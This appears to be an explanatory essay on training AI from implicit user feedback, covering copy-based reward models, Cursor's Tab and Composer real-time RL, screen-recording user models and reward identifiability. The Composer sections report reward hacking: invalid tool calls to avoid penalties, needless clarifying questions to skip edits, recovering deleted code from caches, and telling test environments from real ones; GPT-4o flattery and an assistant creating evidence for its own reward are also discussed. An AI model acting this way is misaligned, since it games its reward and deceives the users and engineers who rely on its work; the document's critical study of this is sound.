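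Suppose users like 60% of a chatbot's factual answers and 60% of its replies in open-ended chat. They copy half of the factual answers they like but only 5% of the chat replies they like, so the developer sees copy rates of 30% and 3%. A reward model that counts every uncopied answer as a failure will score the chatbot ten times higher on facts than on conversation, although users are equally happy with both.

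Each answer belongs to one of four groups, and the developer can identify only the first of them with certainty.

| | Copied? | Factual questions | Open-ended chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked, and the user would act | Yes | 30% | 3% |
| Liked, but the user would not act | No | 30% | 57% |
| Disliked, though the user would have copied a good answer | No | 20% | 2% |
| Disliked, and the user would not act anyway | No | 20% | 38% |

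The chance that a user liked an answer they didn't copy is

P(liked | not copied) = P(liked) × (1 − P(acts)) / (1 − P(liked) × P(acts))

This is 0.30 / 0.70, or 43%, for factual questions and 0.57 / 0.97, or 59%, for chat. The user is therefore more likely than not to have enjoyed an uncopied chat reply.

Statisticians have methods for data with confirmed positives and no confirmed negatives, but these usually assume that every unlabelled case has the same chance of being positive. If factual conversations and chat are equally common here, that chance is 52%. Applying it to both gives an estimated satisfaction rate of 66% for facts and 54% for chat. This is much closer to the truth than ten to one, but it would still push the chatbot away from chat.

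ImplicitRM instead trains two estimators together, one for whether the user liked the answer and one for whether the user would act. It uses their current estimates to divide each uncopied answer among the three possible groups. For example, an uncopied factual answer might count as 43% liked and 57% disliked. ImplicitRM then trains both estimators on these fractional labels and repeats the process.

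Wang and colleagues proved that this gives an unbiased training objective, meaning that on average it matches the objective they would get if they knew every user's true opinion. The proof requires the group probabilities to be correct, but those come from the estimators being trained. Copies alone determine only the product of two rates: how often users like a reply, and how often they copy a reply they like. A copy rate of 3% could mean that users like 60% of replies and copy 5% of those, or that they like 5% and copy 60% of those. Separating the two rates requires something else, such as the structure of the estimators or outside knowledge of when people copy things. A developer could also ask a small random sample of users whether they liked the answer.

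The researchers tested the method on simulated copies. They took three datasets in which people or models had already rated answers, converted the ratings to liked or disliked, and then hid most of this information by randomly deciding which liked answers would produce a copy. They then checked the results against the original ratings using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

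| Dataset | Uncopied counted as disliked | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The biggest improvement came from dropping the assumption that silence means dislike, which several older methods also drop. ImplicitRM added a further, smaller gain on all three datasets. Its advantage over the simple approach was largest when users rarely acted and nearly disappeared when 90% of satisfied users acted. Both parts of the method contributed. On PKU-SafeRLHF, R² fell to 0.68 when the researchers ignored liked answers that nobody copied, and to 0.65 when they stopped the second estimator from learning who was likely to act.

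Copying by real users would be a noisier signal than the simulated copying. The method counts every copy as approval, but people also copy a bad answer to complain about it to a colleague, or copy code to find out why it fails. Wang and colleagues name accidental clicks as a problem for future work.

### Accepting, editing and keeping

When someone edits an AI's draft, the changes show what they would have preferred. In 2024, Ge Gao and colleagues proposed inferring a description of a user's preferences, such as a liking for short, informal emails, from their past edits to a writing assistant's drafts. The assistant then added that description to its instructions for similar tasks, without changing its weights. The method was successful if the user had less to edit next time. In their experiments, GPT-4 simulated the users and made the edits.

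Programming tools are where companies have put the idea into practice on a large scale, because an editor can record what happens to every suggestion. Cursor described an early deployed version in September 2025. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

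0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets a higher average reward by making a suggestion when *p* is above 25% and by making none when it is below. This method doesn't need a separate model to predict acceptance. The reward in the actual product also depends on the size of a suggestion and on jumps to other parts of the code.

Cursor released a new version of Tab to users and collected their reactions to it every 1.5 to 2 hours. The speed matters because the training method needs reactions to the current model, much as WildReward's benefits depended on fresh answers. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), but Tab showed them fewer that they didn't want.

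One small open-source version of such a loop treats missing feedback as negative feedback. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, the editor reports a rejection if the programmer has not pressed Tab within ten seconds. If someone spends eleven seconds reading a long suggestion and then accepts it, the editor has already reported a rejection.

Other companies use reactions less directly. GitHub trained the model behind Copilot's next-edit suggestions with an automated grader that judges their quality. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12% higher acceptance rate and 20% more "accepted and retained characters" for the company's code completions. The second measure is stricter, since a programmer can accept a line and then delete it. Engineers at Cognition, which makes the Windsurf editor, use feedback from production to help decide what to change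 before the next training run. For example, they found that their agent lacked efficient tools for looking up definitions, so they built some and retrained it.

### Composer's five-hour loop

In March 2026, Cursor described a much more ambitious version of the Tab loop for Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. Composer can read files, run commands and change many parts of a program in one session. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they wanted reactions from real users because a user is much harder to simulate than a computer.

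Each cycle begins with billions of tokens (the fragments of text a language model reads and writes) from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor's software converts what users did into rewards, and the training system uses these to adjust all of the model's weights. Engineers then test the new version to check that it hasn't unexpectedly become worse. If it passes, it goes out to users, and their reactions feed the next cycle. Each cycle takes about five hours.

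Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of users. With the new training, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. If these are relative changes and 80 of every 100 edits stayed in the code before, about 82 would stay afterwards. That gain is modest, but useful if the company can repeat it. However, an edit can stay because nobody has looked at it, and a user who gives up on Composer sends no dissatisfied follow-up, so both measures can miss failures.

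A reward for a whole session also gives little information about which step went wrong. For a later model, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more precise method. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, the training system inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools. It then trains the model to respond as if the hint were there, even when it isn't. In Jin and colleagues' rewrites, the chatbot similarly uses a user's comment to produce a better answer, then learns to give that answer without the comment.

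SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the editor Grok Build in December (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). Neither company appears to have announced whether the five-hour loop continues.

### Two ways Composer avoided bad rewards

Composer sometimes makes an invalid tool call, for example by asking to read a file in the wrong format. Cursor at first left these sessions out of the training data, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

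To see why, suppose a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 1, and Composer succeeds at a certain kind of task 20% of the time. An honest attempt scores −0.6 on average. A broken call scores 0, so it is the better choice under that reward. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

In the other hack, Composer avoided penalties by asking clarifying questions instead of writing code, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But the reward never made asking another question worse than making a risky edit, so the share of sessions with edits fell sharply. Cursor changed the reward and the share stabilised.

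Tab also earns zero for doing nothing, but in its case this was intended. A programmer who is typing hasn't asked for a suggestion, so users want Tab to stay quiet when it's unsure, and the zero made it less distracting. But a programmer who asks Composer to fix a bug wants the bug fixed, and earning zero for doing nothing let Composer avoid difficult work.

### Do real users make hacks easier to catch?

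Jackson and colleagues accept that real-time training gives a model more to exploit, because any step from data collection to reward calculation may contain a mistake. But they argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will object, which helps reveal the flaw the model exploited.

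Some hacks work only because the task is artificial. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, said that the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and tries tricks in the fake one. Composer 2.5 found such hacks in training tasks that Cursor created by deleting a feature from working software and having the model rebuild it. In one task, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct a missing interface. When a programmer asks for a new feature, there is no deleted version to recover, so the first trick would be useless in ordinary work.

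The rest of the argument is weaker, because a model that cheats in a simulation can leave plenty of evidence besides its score. Cursor caught the Composer 2.5 hacks in simulated training too, using AI agents that monitored the model's work. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that engineers noticed the model writing long passages of reasoning into code comments, or using only the terminal, in simulated sessions. They added rewards for better behaviour when needed.

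Users may not have caught the hacks in the real-time loop either. Cursor found the clarifying questions "through monitoring", which probably means that someone saw the editing rate drop. Any annoyance users felt had not stopped the reward from encouraging the behaviour. Complaints about the broken tool calls could not affect the reward at all, because the training system discarded those sessions.

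Cursor's reasoning also depends on the reward truly capturing what users want. If it does, Jackson and colleagues write, then a higher reward means a better model. That is true by definition, but in both of Cursor's cases the reward had a flaw that engineers had to find and fix after the model had exploited it.

Users are most likely to expose a reward hack that annoys them at once, such as a tool that keeps failing, and much less likely to expose one they enjoy. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered people, although many users had liked it in tests. A programmer may also be happy for months with code that looks right but contains a security hole.

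A fair test would be to train two copies of a model with the same flaw in their rewards, one in simulation and the other on real users, and measure how long engineers took to notice the flaw in each. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. It would also have to include the harm to users, since people in Cursor's loop were working with Composer while it was learning to avoid their requests.

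Real users give engineers more behaviour to observe, and real tasks remove some tricks that work only in a simulation. But the loop trains the model on what users do soon after an edit, and Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer tasks and people check on them only every few hours. They think it will also be clearer, because the user will judge a finished piece of work. Even then, if a programmer discovers in June that an edit from March has been losing customers' orders, Cursor will have replaced the version of the model that made the edit long ago.

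## Can software read longer-term goals from days of computer use?

Composer usually learns from what a programmer does within an hour of an edit. Many goals people care about take months or years to reach, and the evidence for them is scattered across emails, calendars, searches and half-finished documents. Since 2025, researchers have built software that records a person's screen for days and describes what that person seems to want. People mostly agree with these descriptions, but it is harder to show that the descriptions are correct.

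Checking what someone did is much easier. In *The Invisible Mentor*, Yan, Head and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to reconstruct people's steps in Excel from screen recordings. The model was over 90% accurate on 14 common spreadsheet actions across 25 real sessions. Anyone can replay a recording to see whether the user sorted a column, but it doesn't show why they wanted the column sorted.

### From screenshots to statements

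*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that turns computer use into written statements about the user. It takes screenshots as the user types and clicks, and an AI model transcribes the screen and describes what the user is doing. A language model then writes statements about the user, gives its reasons and rates its confidence in each statement from 1 to 10. From a message about a friend's wedding, for example, it might conclude with a confidence of 10 that the user is invited. It might also infer that the user needs to buy or rent a suit, but with a confidence of only 4, because nobody has mentioned a suit.

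When the language model writes a new statement, the program searches for related stored statements, favouring recent ones. If it finds a similar one, the model rewrites the two together and sets a new confidence. In one example, the program had stored, with a confidence of 6, that the user periodically looked at ice cream recipes while writing. It then observed the user sending such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The revised statement was that the user "is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10. Confidence can also fall when observations conflict, and the program hides statements that reach zero but doesn't delete them.

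The revised statement about ice cream makes a stronger claim than either original, yet it has a higher confidence score. The language model generated that score itself, and its scores need not follow Bayes' rule.

Shaikh and colleagues also built an assistant, Gumbo, that uses these statements to suggest help. It interrupts the user if the expected benefit is greater than that of staying silent, which works out as

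P > cost of a useless interruption / (benefit + cost of a useless interruption + cost of a missed chance)

where P is the probability that the user will find the suggestion useful. If a good suggestion is worth 5 points, a useless interruption costs 4 and a missed chance costs 1, Gumbo should speak up when P is above 40%. But the language model estimates all four quantities, and the researchers found that too many suggestions still got through, so they limited Gumbo to one a minute.

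### How accurate are the statements and their confidence levels?

In the main test, 18 people each gave the program their last 200 emails and judged ten of the resulting statements as true or false. They judged 76% to be true. The figure was 73% for a simpler version that couldn't search its older statements and 74% for one that couldn't revise them either, so searching and revising made no clear difference to accuracy. When people compared statements side by side, however, they preferred the full version's 62% of the time. Shaikh and colleagues point out that accuracy alone is easy to achieve, since a program could just report that the user is using a computer.

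Shaikh and colleagues evaluated the confidence levels with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. A statement with a confidence of 0.8 scores 0.04 if it is true and 0.64 if it is false, so lower scores are better. The full version scored 0.17, while the version that could revise but not search scored 0.36. They call the full version well calibrated, but a program that gave every statement a confidence of 0.76 would have done almost as well, with a score of 0.18.

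The result was worse in a second study, in which five people ran Gumbo on their own computers for five days. They accepted 79% of the statements, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 a program would have scored by assigning 50% to everything. Most of the error came from confidence levels that were too low, which is fairly safe in an assistant that only makes suggestions. The levels can still help to rank statements, since people in the email study accepted every statement with a confidence of 10, but an assistant shouldn't treat them as probabilities.

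Some mistakes came from material that other people had put on the screen. One participant noticed statements based on a phishing email, which the program had treated as evidence of the participant's own interests. Other statements were accurate but unwelcome. The program described one participant as struggling to fix bugs in a research project, and that participant found statements of this kind judgmental.

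### Tempo and long-term strivings

Most of these statements describe what someone is doing or likes. Tempo, a later Stanford system, is designed to infer what the activity is for. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) uses the psychologist Robert Emmons's idea of a striving, which is a pursuit that someone keeps returning to in different parts of their life. Tempo builds up to strivings through three lower levels, shown here with an invented example about the Spanish learner.

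| Level | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | One step on the screen | Searches for "how to order food in Spanish" |
| Action | Steps with the same immediate purpose | Collects phrases to use in a restaurant |
| Activity | Recurring actions with a shared motive | Prepares for a summer visit to the in-laws |
| Striving | A lasting pursuit behind several activities | Wants to be close to a partner's family |

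Each level involves more guesswork than the one below. Someone who collects restaurant phrases may be planning a holiday alone, and more screenshots may not show whether they are. Researchers have proved a general version of this problem. Before it starts, Tempo therefore asks each user twelve questions about their roles, daily routine, sources of stress and what matters most to them in areas such as work, health and relationships. Users can also correct its conclusions later.

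Sapkota and colleagues tested Tempo for a week with 14 people, excluding five others who dropped out or produced too little data. Participants rated how far they agreed that each striving described something they actually did or tried to do, from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). The mean rating was 1.25, and 80% of ratings were 1 or above. These results are based on about five strivings per person, or roughly 70 in total.

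The researchers ran two reduced versions on the same screenshots. One lacked the user's answers to the twelve questions. The other lacked both the answers and the levels, and inferred strivings directly from recent observations.

| | Full Tempo | Without the answers | Without answers or levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy ratings of 1 or above | 80% | 79% | 79% |
| Strivings per person | 4.9 | 6.1 | 6.6 |
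| Mean rating for "reflects what matters to me, not just what I happen to do" | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.07 |

Accuracy was therefore almost the same whether or not Tempo had the answers or the levels. But the levels improved people's ratings of the whole set of strivings by an average of about 0.7 points across three questions (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.3). The difference was largest on the question in the last row.

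The answers improved ratings of individual strivings by about 0.3 points. Most of the gain was in ratings of whether a striving captured something that currently mattered to the person, where the positive share rose from 73% to 87%. But participants had just told Tempo what mattered to them, so some of the gain may come from Tempo repeating their own answers. Participants also noticed cases where Tempo inferred too much from an answer. One person objected, "I am not pivoting to a career as a software engineer."

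### Letting people edit their goals

Tempo's users can reword a striving, merge two strivings, move an activity from one to another, or remove anything that is wrong. The software keeps these edits and blocks later updates that would overwrite them. In one case, Tempo treated an author's messages about ethics paperwork as part of an effort to become better known among fellow researchers. The author removed that activity, and Tempo moved the messages to a research activity and merged two strivings.

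Participants edited one set of strivings with all the levels visible and another with only the screenshots behind each striving. With the levels, 93% felt they could understand why Tempo had produced each goal, compared with 43% with screenshots alone. Across seven questions about the editing process, the version with levels scored almost a point higher. However, it also showed strivings from the full system, while the screenshot version showed strivings from the most reduced version of the system, so some of the advantage may come from better strivings.

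The study also had only one editing session, so it can't show whether corrections made Tempo's later conclusions more accurate. Participants couldn't always correct a goal they could tell was wrong. One said they didn't "really know what the goal is myself" and wanted Tempo to offer alternatives.

### Behaviour latticing and deeper insights

*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, April 2026), from another Stanford team, goes further in searching for motives. A language model looks for patterns and contradictions in a day's observations and writes "insights" about why the person acted as they did. It then combines insights from several days into broader ones. The same observation can support several insights. For example, taking on extra work for the lab might suggest that someone tends to overcommit, or that they are avoiding a more important task.

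Nine people, nearly all graduate students in computer science, compared these insights with statements from a General User Model. One statement was that a participant used an online timer in his work sessions. The corresponding insight was that his use of productivity tools showed an intention to work but was often a reaction to tasks piling up. Participants gave 174 ratings in total, on the same scale from −3 to +3.

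| | Insights | General User Model |
|---|---|---|
| "Reveals something important about who I am, not just what I do" | 1.17 | −0.37 |
| "This statement about me is accurate" | 1.30 | 1.72 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the insights are deeper "without sacrificing accuracy". The difference in depth is large and statistically clear. They ran three tests of whether a gap in accuracy this big could easily arise by chance. A paired t-test gave a probability of 0.08, and a model that allowed for each person rating many statements gave 0.09, both just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the differences, gave 0.04, just below the threshold.

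These results don't show that the two kinds of statement are equally accurate. In the second test, the insights scored an estimated 0.43 points lower. The p-value of 0.09 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.9 points lower to 0.1 points higher, so the loss of accuracy could be substantial. Some loss would be natural, because an interpretation can be wrong even when every observation behind it is right.

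The method also encourages interpretation. Its instructions define an insight as a "remarkable realization" and call for at least three from each set of observations, however ordinary the day was. One participant called some of the results "dramatized". Another learned that cooking with friends was in tension with his research and wondered whether he had a problem, then decided that the tension was real but harmless.

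The researchers then used the insights to steer an agent called Dawn. Twelve other people recorded their screens for at least four days. Dawn used the first three days to form insights and the last to find tasks it could help with. For one participant's report on AI and social media, an ordinary agent proposed writing an outline. Dawn had inferred that the participant switched between apps when work felt uncertain, so it proposed dividing the report into small steps with scheduled breaks.

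Participants rated 140 proposals for 35 tasks. On a scale from 1 to 7, Dawn's proposals scored 4.60 for addressing the person's underlying needs, against 3.84 for the ordinary agent's. Both scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. These ratings are better evidence than agreement with a description, because people were judging something the description had helped to produce. But the comparison favoured Dawn, since the researchers kept only tasks where a language model predicted that personal knowledge would make a large difference. The ordinary agent also received only facts related to the task, for example that the user was writing a proposal with her adviser. Broader facts about the user, like those in a General User Model, might have helped as much as the insights did.

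### Do models know when help is wanted?

An assistant can correctly identify someone's goal and still interrupt at a bad time. Timing is easier to test than a description of motives, because people's behaviour gives some indication of when they want help.

For *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected more than 500 hours of computer use, mostly from students. They divided it into 28,528 events, about a quarter of which involved an AI tool. Given the previous five minutes of activity, models had to predict whether the person was about to use AI. To make this harder, the researchers included similar moments when the person did not.

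The best model without extra training, DeepSeek-V3.2, was right 64.4% of the time. Several others predicted a need for help at almost every moment. GPT-4o-mini, for example, caught 96% of the moments when help was needed, but only 53% of its positive predictions were right. The published figures imply that help was needed in about half the test moments, so a program that always answered yes would have been right about half the time. All these models are well behind today's best, so the scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

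Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 57.3% to 74.0% after training on just 741 real examples, but only to 62.1% with the same number of artificial ones. The real examples showed people turning to AI in bursts with long gaps between them, whereas a language model simulating their decisions spread its requests much more evenly.

Opening an AI tool is an imperfect sign that someone wants help from an assistant. People may want help without thinking to ask, or may open a chatbot to work through a problem at their own pace and dislike getting unrequested answers.

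Researchers from NVIDIA and other institutions tested an assistant that learns from how people respond to its offers. Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Personalization*, gave the assistant, called Coco, to ten people for a week. The part that observes the screen runs on the user's own hardware. They scored its timing with

F1 = 2 × welcome offers / (2 × welcome offers + unwanted offers + missed requests)

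An offer counted as welcome if the user gave it a thumbs-up, and as unwanted if they gave it a thumbs-down or dismissed it unread. A missed request was one the user made while Coco was silent. If someone welcomed five offers, rejected five and had to ask four times, the score would be 10/19, or 0.53. The average score rose from 0.199 to 0.515 over the week. On the first day, six of the ten people scored zero because Coco made no offer they found helpful.

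Coco learned by rewriting its own instructions. On an author's computer, it first treated a visible "TODO" as a sign that help might be welcome. By the fifth day, it offered help when the author was filling in a "TODO" but not when they were scrolling through the document. By the seventh, it also did not offer help when they were adding material they had already checked.

The improvement is encouraging, but all ten people used the version that learns, so the study can't show how much of it came from Coco's learning and how much from changes in how people used Coco. The score would also rise if users stopped asking Coco for help. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed occasions when people wanted help but didn't ask.

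In a separate test with simulated users and the same model that the ten people used, rewriting the instructions raised the average score from 0.19 to 0.48. Giving the model the exact description that defined each simulated user raised it only to 0.39. But rewriting the instructions also increased false alarms from about 5% to 25%, and it didn't improve the score for a simulated user who wanted help only when stuck. An assistant that offers help more readily may suit most people but annoy those who want to work things out for themselves.

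### What does it mean when people agree with a description?

The evidence about long-term goals comes mainly from people rating statements about themselves. Their judgement matters because they know things about their lives that no screenshot shows, but people also accept descriptions that would fit almost anyone. In 1948, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality assessment, which they thought was individual. On average, they rated its accuracy at 4.3 out of 5.

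Sapkota and colleagues raise this problem, known as the Barnum effect, and report that several participants accepted strivings they found validating without checking the evidence. Flattery may have contributed, since it is more pleasant to be told that you are "asserting creative and technical agency" than that you are making a game instead of studying. Unflattering statements can also be vague. One General User Model generated the statement that a participant might feel stressed by unread emails and notifications, which is true of many people who use email.

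A simple check would be to mix in statements about other participants. If people accepted 75% of those too, an 80% acceptance rate for their own would mean very little. The evaluations of General User Models, Tempo and behaviour latticing instead compared different methods on the same person's data. The check would be especially useful with groups like these, because a statement about deadlines and an adviser would fit most graduate students.

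The short periods cause other problems. One person in the latticing research felt that the insights described who she was during spring break. A week of computer use can reveal a long-standing pursuit, but not whether the person will still care about it next year. Some of Tempo's users changed their behaviour because it was recording, and one blocked WhatsApp for the week. Work also dominated the strivings, since family life and health seldom appear on a laptop.

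A stronger test would have the software write down its conclusions and then predict choices it hasn't seen, such as whether the Spanish learner will book lessons next month. Researchers could compare its predictions with those of a program that assumes people will repeat last week's behaviour. Accurate predictions wouldn't prove that the inferred goal was right, but a vague description would no longer score well just because it sounded true.

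### From a description to a reward

These systems mostly steer an assistant with stored text. Gumbo and Dawn retrieve relevant statements and add them to a language model's instructions, without changing the model's weights. When a user gives one of Gumbo's suggestions a thumbs-down, the program stores the dislike as a sentence. Coco's instructions changed during the week with real users, but Shao and colleagues report training weights only in the test with simulated users. ProAgentBench did train models on real behaviour, but to predict when someone would open an AI tool. It didn't use a description of anyone's long-term goals as the reward.

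To do that, a developer would need a way to score what the assistant does against the description. If the description is "wants to learn Spanish", a judging model could give points for each finished lesson, but someone can finish lessons without learning much. Waiting to see whether they can hold a conversation would measure the goal better, but might take a year and wouldn't show which of the assistant's actions had helped. The developer would also have to decide how to weigh Spanish against sleep, work and an evening off. Tempo can identify strivings that compete for someone's time, but not how much of one the person would give up for another.

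The confidence levels would also have to be accurate probabilities. Suppose the assistant earns 2 points for a reminder to study if the user wants to learn Spanish and loses 3 if they don't. If the true probability that they do is 80%, the reminder scores 1 point on average. But if the stored confidence is only 50%, the expected score comes out at minus half a point, and training would teach the assistant not to send the reminder.

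Finally, the developer would have to stop the assistant from creating the evidence for its own reward. If the assistant opens a Spanish lesson every evening and the user model treats the resulting screenshots as the learner's own choices, the model will assign a higher probability to the learner wanting to learn Spanish, and the assistant will get a higher reward for opening the next lesson. The program would need to record whether the learner or the assistant opened each window, and give more weight to what the learner does when the assistant isn't intervening.

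## Can behaviour alone reveal what a person wants?

Even a complete record of what someone does, free of any interference from an assistant, may not reveal what they want. A goal is identifiable from some kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would single it out. Goals are not identifiable from behaviour alone, for two reasons. First, many different rewards lead a rational person to the same choices, which is often harmless. Second, an observer can't separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. This is the more serious problem, because the same choices can then fit opposite goals.

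### Many rewards, the same choices

A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, as in the example of the commuter who cared about nothing. Rewards that are far from zero can also be impossible to tell apart by behaviour alone.

Suppose Nadia is either outside a gym or inside it, and each move takes an hour. Staying outside is worth 0 to her. Going in takes effort, which is worth −1. Once inside, she trains and leaves feeling good, which is worth 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, a visit is worth −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7, so she goes.

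Now give each place an arbitrary number Φ, called its potential, and change the reward of every move by the rule

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next place) − Φ(current place)

where γ is the discount factor. This is potential-based shaping. If Φ is 0 outside and 30 inside, the rewards become:

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay outside | 0 | 0 |
| Go in | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 30 = 26 |
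| Train and leave | 3 | 3 − 30 = −27 |

A visit is now worth 26 + 0.9 × (−27), which is again 1.7. Nadia's visits fit both rewards equally well, even though the original describes someone who puts up with the gym for how she feels afterwards and the shaped one describes someone who loves arriving and hates leaving.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) measures how much of a person's reward function remains undetermined when their choices are close to optimal but somewhat random. With ten situations and three possible actions in each, a reward function consists of 30 numbers, one for each action in each situation. The person's choices provide only 20 independent constraints on those numbers, because the three probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. Ten of the numbers can therefore still be chosen freely.

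An assistant that helps Nadia with her usual visits will give the same advice under either reward. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to all of them, doesn't change the advice either. Shaping also leaves the advice unchanged in a new environment if the shaped reward covers every possible move and the assistant uses the same discount factor.

Problems start when one of those conditions fails. Suppose the gym opens a café where visitors can sit all day, which Nadia has never done. An assistant that has inferred the shaped reward, and assumes that sitting in the café is worth 0, will advise her to go in and never leave, because she would collect the 26 points and avoid losing 27. To match the original reward, the assistant would have to subtract 3 points for every hour in the café, but it cannot learn that number from Nadia's past visits. Changing the discount factor also causes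 problems. At 0.99, a visit is worth 1.97 under the original reward and −0.73 under the shaped one, so the two rewards lead to opposite advice.

One answer is to watch the same person in several environments. If Nadia ignores the café and keeps training, the assistant learns more about what she values. Cao and colleagues proved that observing behaviour driven by the same reward under two discount factors, or in environments that differ enough, determines that reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions for identifying a reward shared by two or three people who act in different environments. These results remove the first kind of ambiguity, but they assume that wants stay the same, which isn't true of people who learn or change. They also assume that the observer knows how each environment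 works and that everyone acts almost optimally in it.

Mistakes can sometimes make behaviour more informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole regardless of which of two nearby rewards is larger, so an observer can't tell from their route which one they prefer. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward. The observer can infer the preference from that route only if they know the person is an optimist, which behaviour alone doesn't establish.

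### Three readings of one habit

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into two parts. One is the reward, and the other is a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes:

policy = planner(reward)

An observer sees only the policy and has to work out both of the others. Suppose a man called Tom always takes the stairs at work. At least three explanations fit:

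| Reading | How Tom chooses | What Tom wants | How to help him in a new building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Picks the action with the highest reward | Stairs 1, lift 0 | Show him the stairs |
| Anti-rational | Picks the action with the lowest reward | Stairs −1, lift 0 | Take him to the lift |
| Indifferent | Takes the stairs whatever the rewards are | Nothing: every reward is 0 | It makes no difference |

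All three predict that Tom will take the stairs tomorrow. Nobody would seriously believe the second, but that is because of what we already believe about people, not because of Tom's behaviour.

The theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof is short because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the policy. An observer who treats every planner as possible therefore can't rule out any reward. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever a helper does, some possible reward would make its loss at least half the worst loss any helper could cause.

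Watching Tom in more buildings doesn't help, because each reading can include a planner that predicts what he does in all of them. Bayes' rule can't separate the readings either, because every observation multiplies their probabilities by the same number and leaves their ratio unchanged. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the theorem, points out that this wouldn't matter for two scientific theories, since either would do for making predictions. It matters here because a helper has to choose between the stairs and the lift.

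Two opposite readings of the same behaviour can also both be believable. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, a poker player holds a very strong hand that only one unlikely combination can beat. Her opponent bets confidently, and she calls, matching his bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he holds the winning cards. The two rewards are exact negatives of each other here. We could probably tell which is right by watching her play when she knows his cards, but even then we would rely on assumptions about how people think.

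### Why the simplest explanation isn't enough

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea by measuring an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

A full explanation contains a planner and a reward. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so the explanation can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The indifferent reading of Tom is essentially that program plus a line that sets every reward to zero. The rational reading needs a short rule that gives 1 point to whatever Tom does, and the anti-rational reading adds two minus signs to that. All three are therefore about as short as an explanation can be.

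A sensible account of a real person is probably longer than the three crude readings, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can change how much people will pay for something. A full account would have to include how strong this effect is for each product, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for short programs would then favour the crude readings.

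The researchers proved that the crude readings are short in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They argue, but don't prove, that a sensible account is longer. Their case against simplicity doesn't depend on that argument, because reversing both the planner and the reward of any sensible account gives another that fits just as well, is almost as short and leads to the opposite recommendation. They also found that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

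### What people assume about each other

People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs, which they call normative assumptions, about which wants are likely and which ways of pursuing them are reasonable. These beliefs can't come from observing behaviour alone.

A developer can write some of these assumptions down, for example, that people choose better options more often or undervalue delayed benefits. The theorem then no longer applies, because it relies on allowing every possible planner. But the answer depends on the assumptions, which is why the Spanish learner's three evenings gave 8% under one model and 57% under another.

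A wrong assumption about how people err can be worse than no assumption. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still doesn't finish in time. Most people would conclude that the student underestimated the work. A system that assumes people overvalue immediate pleasure might instead infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. It could then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

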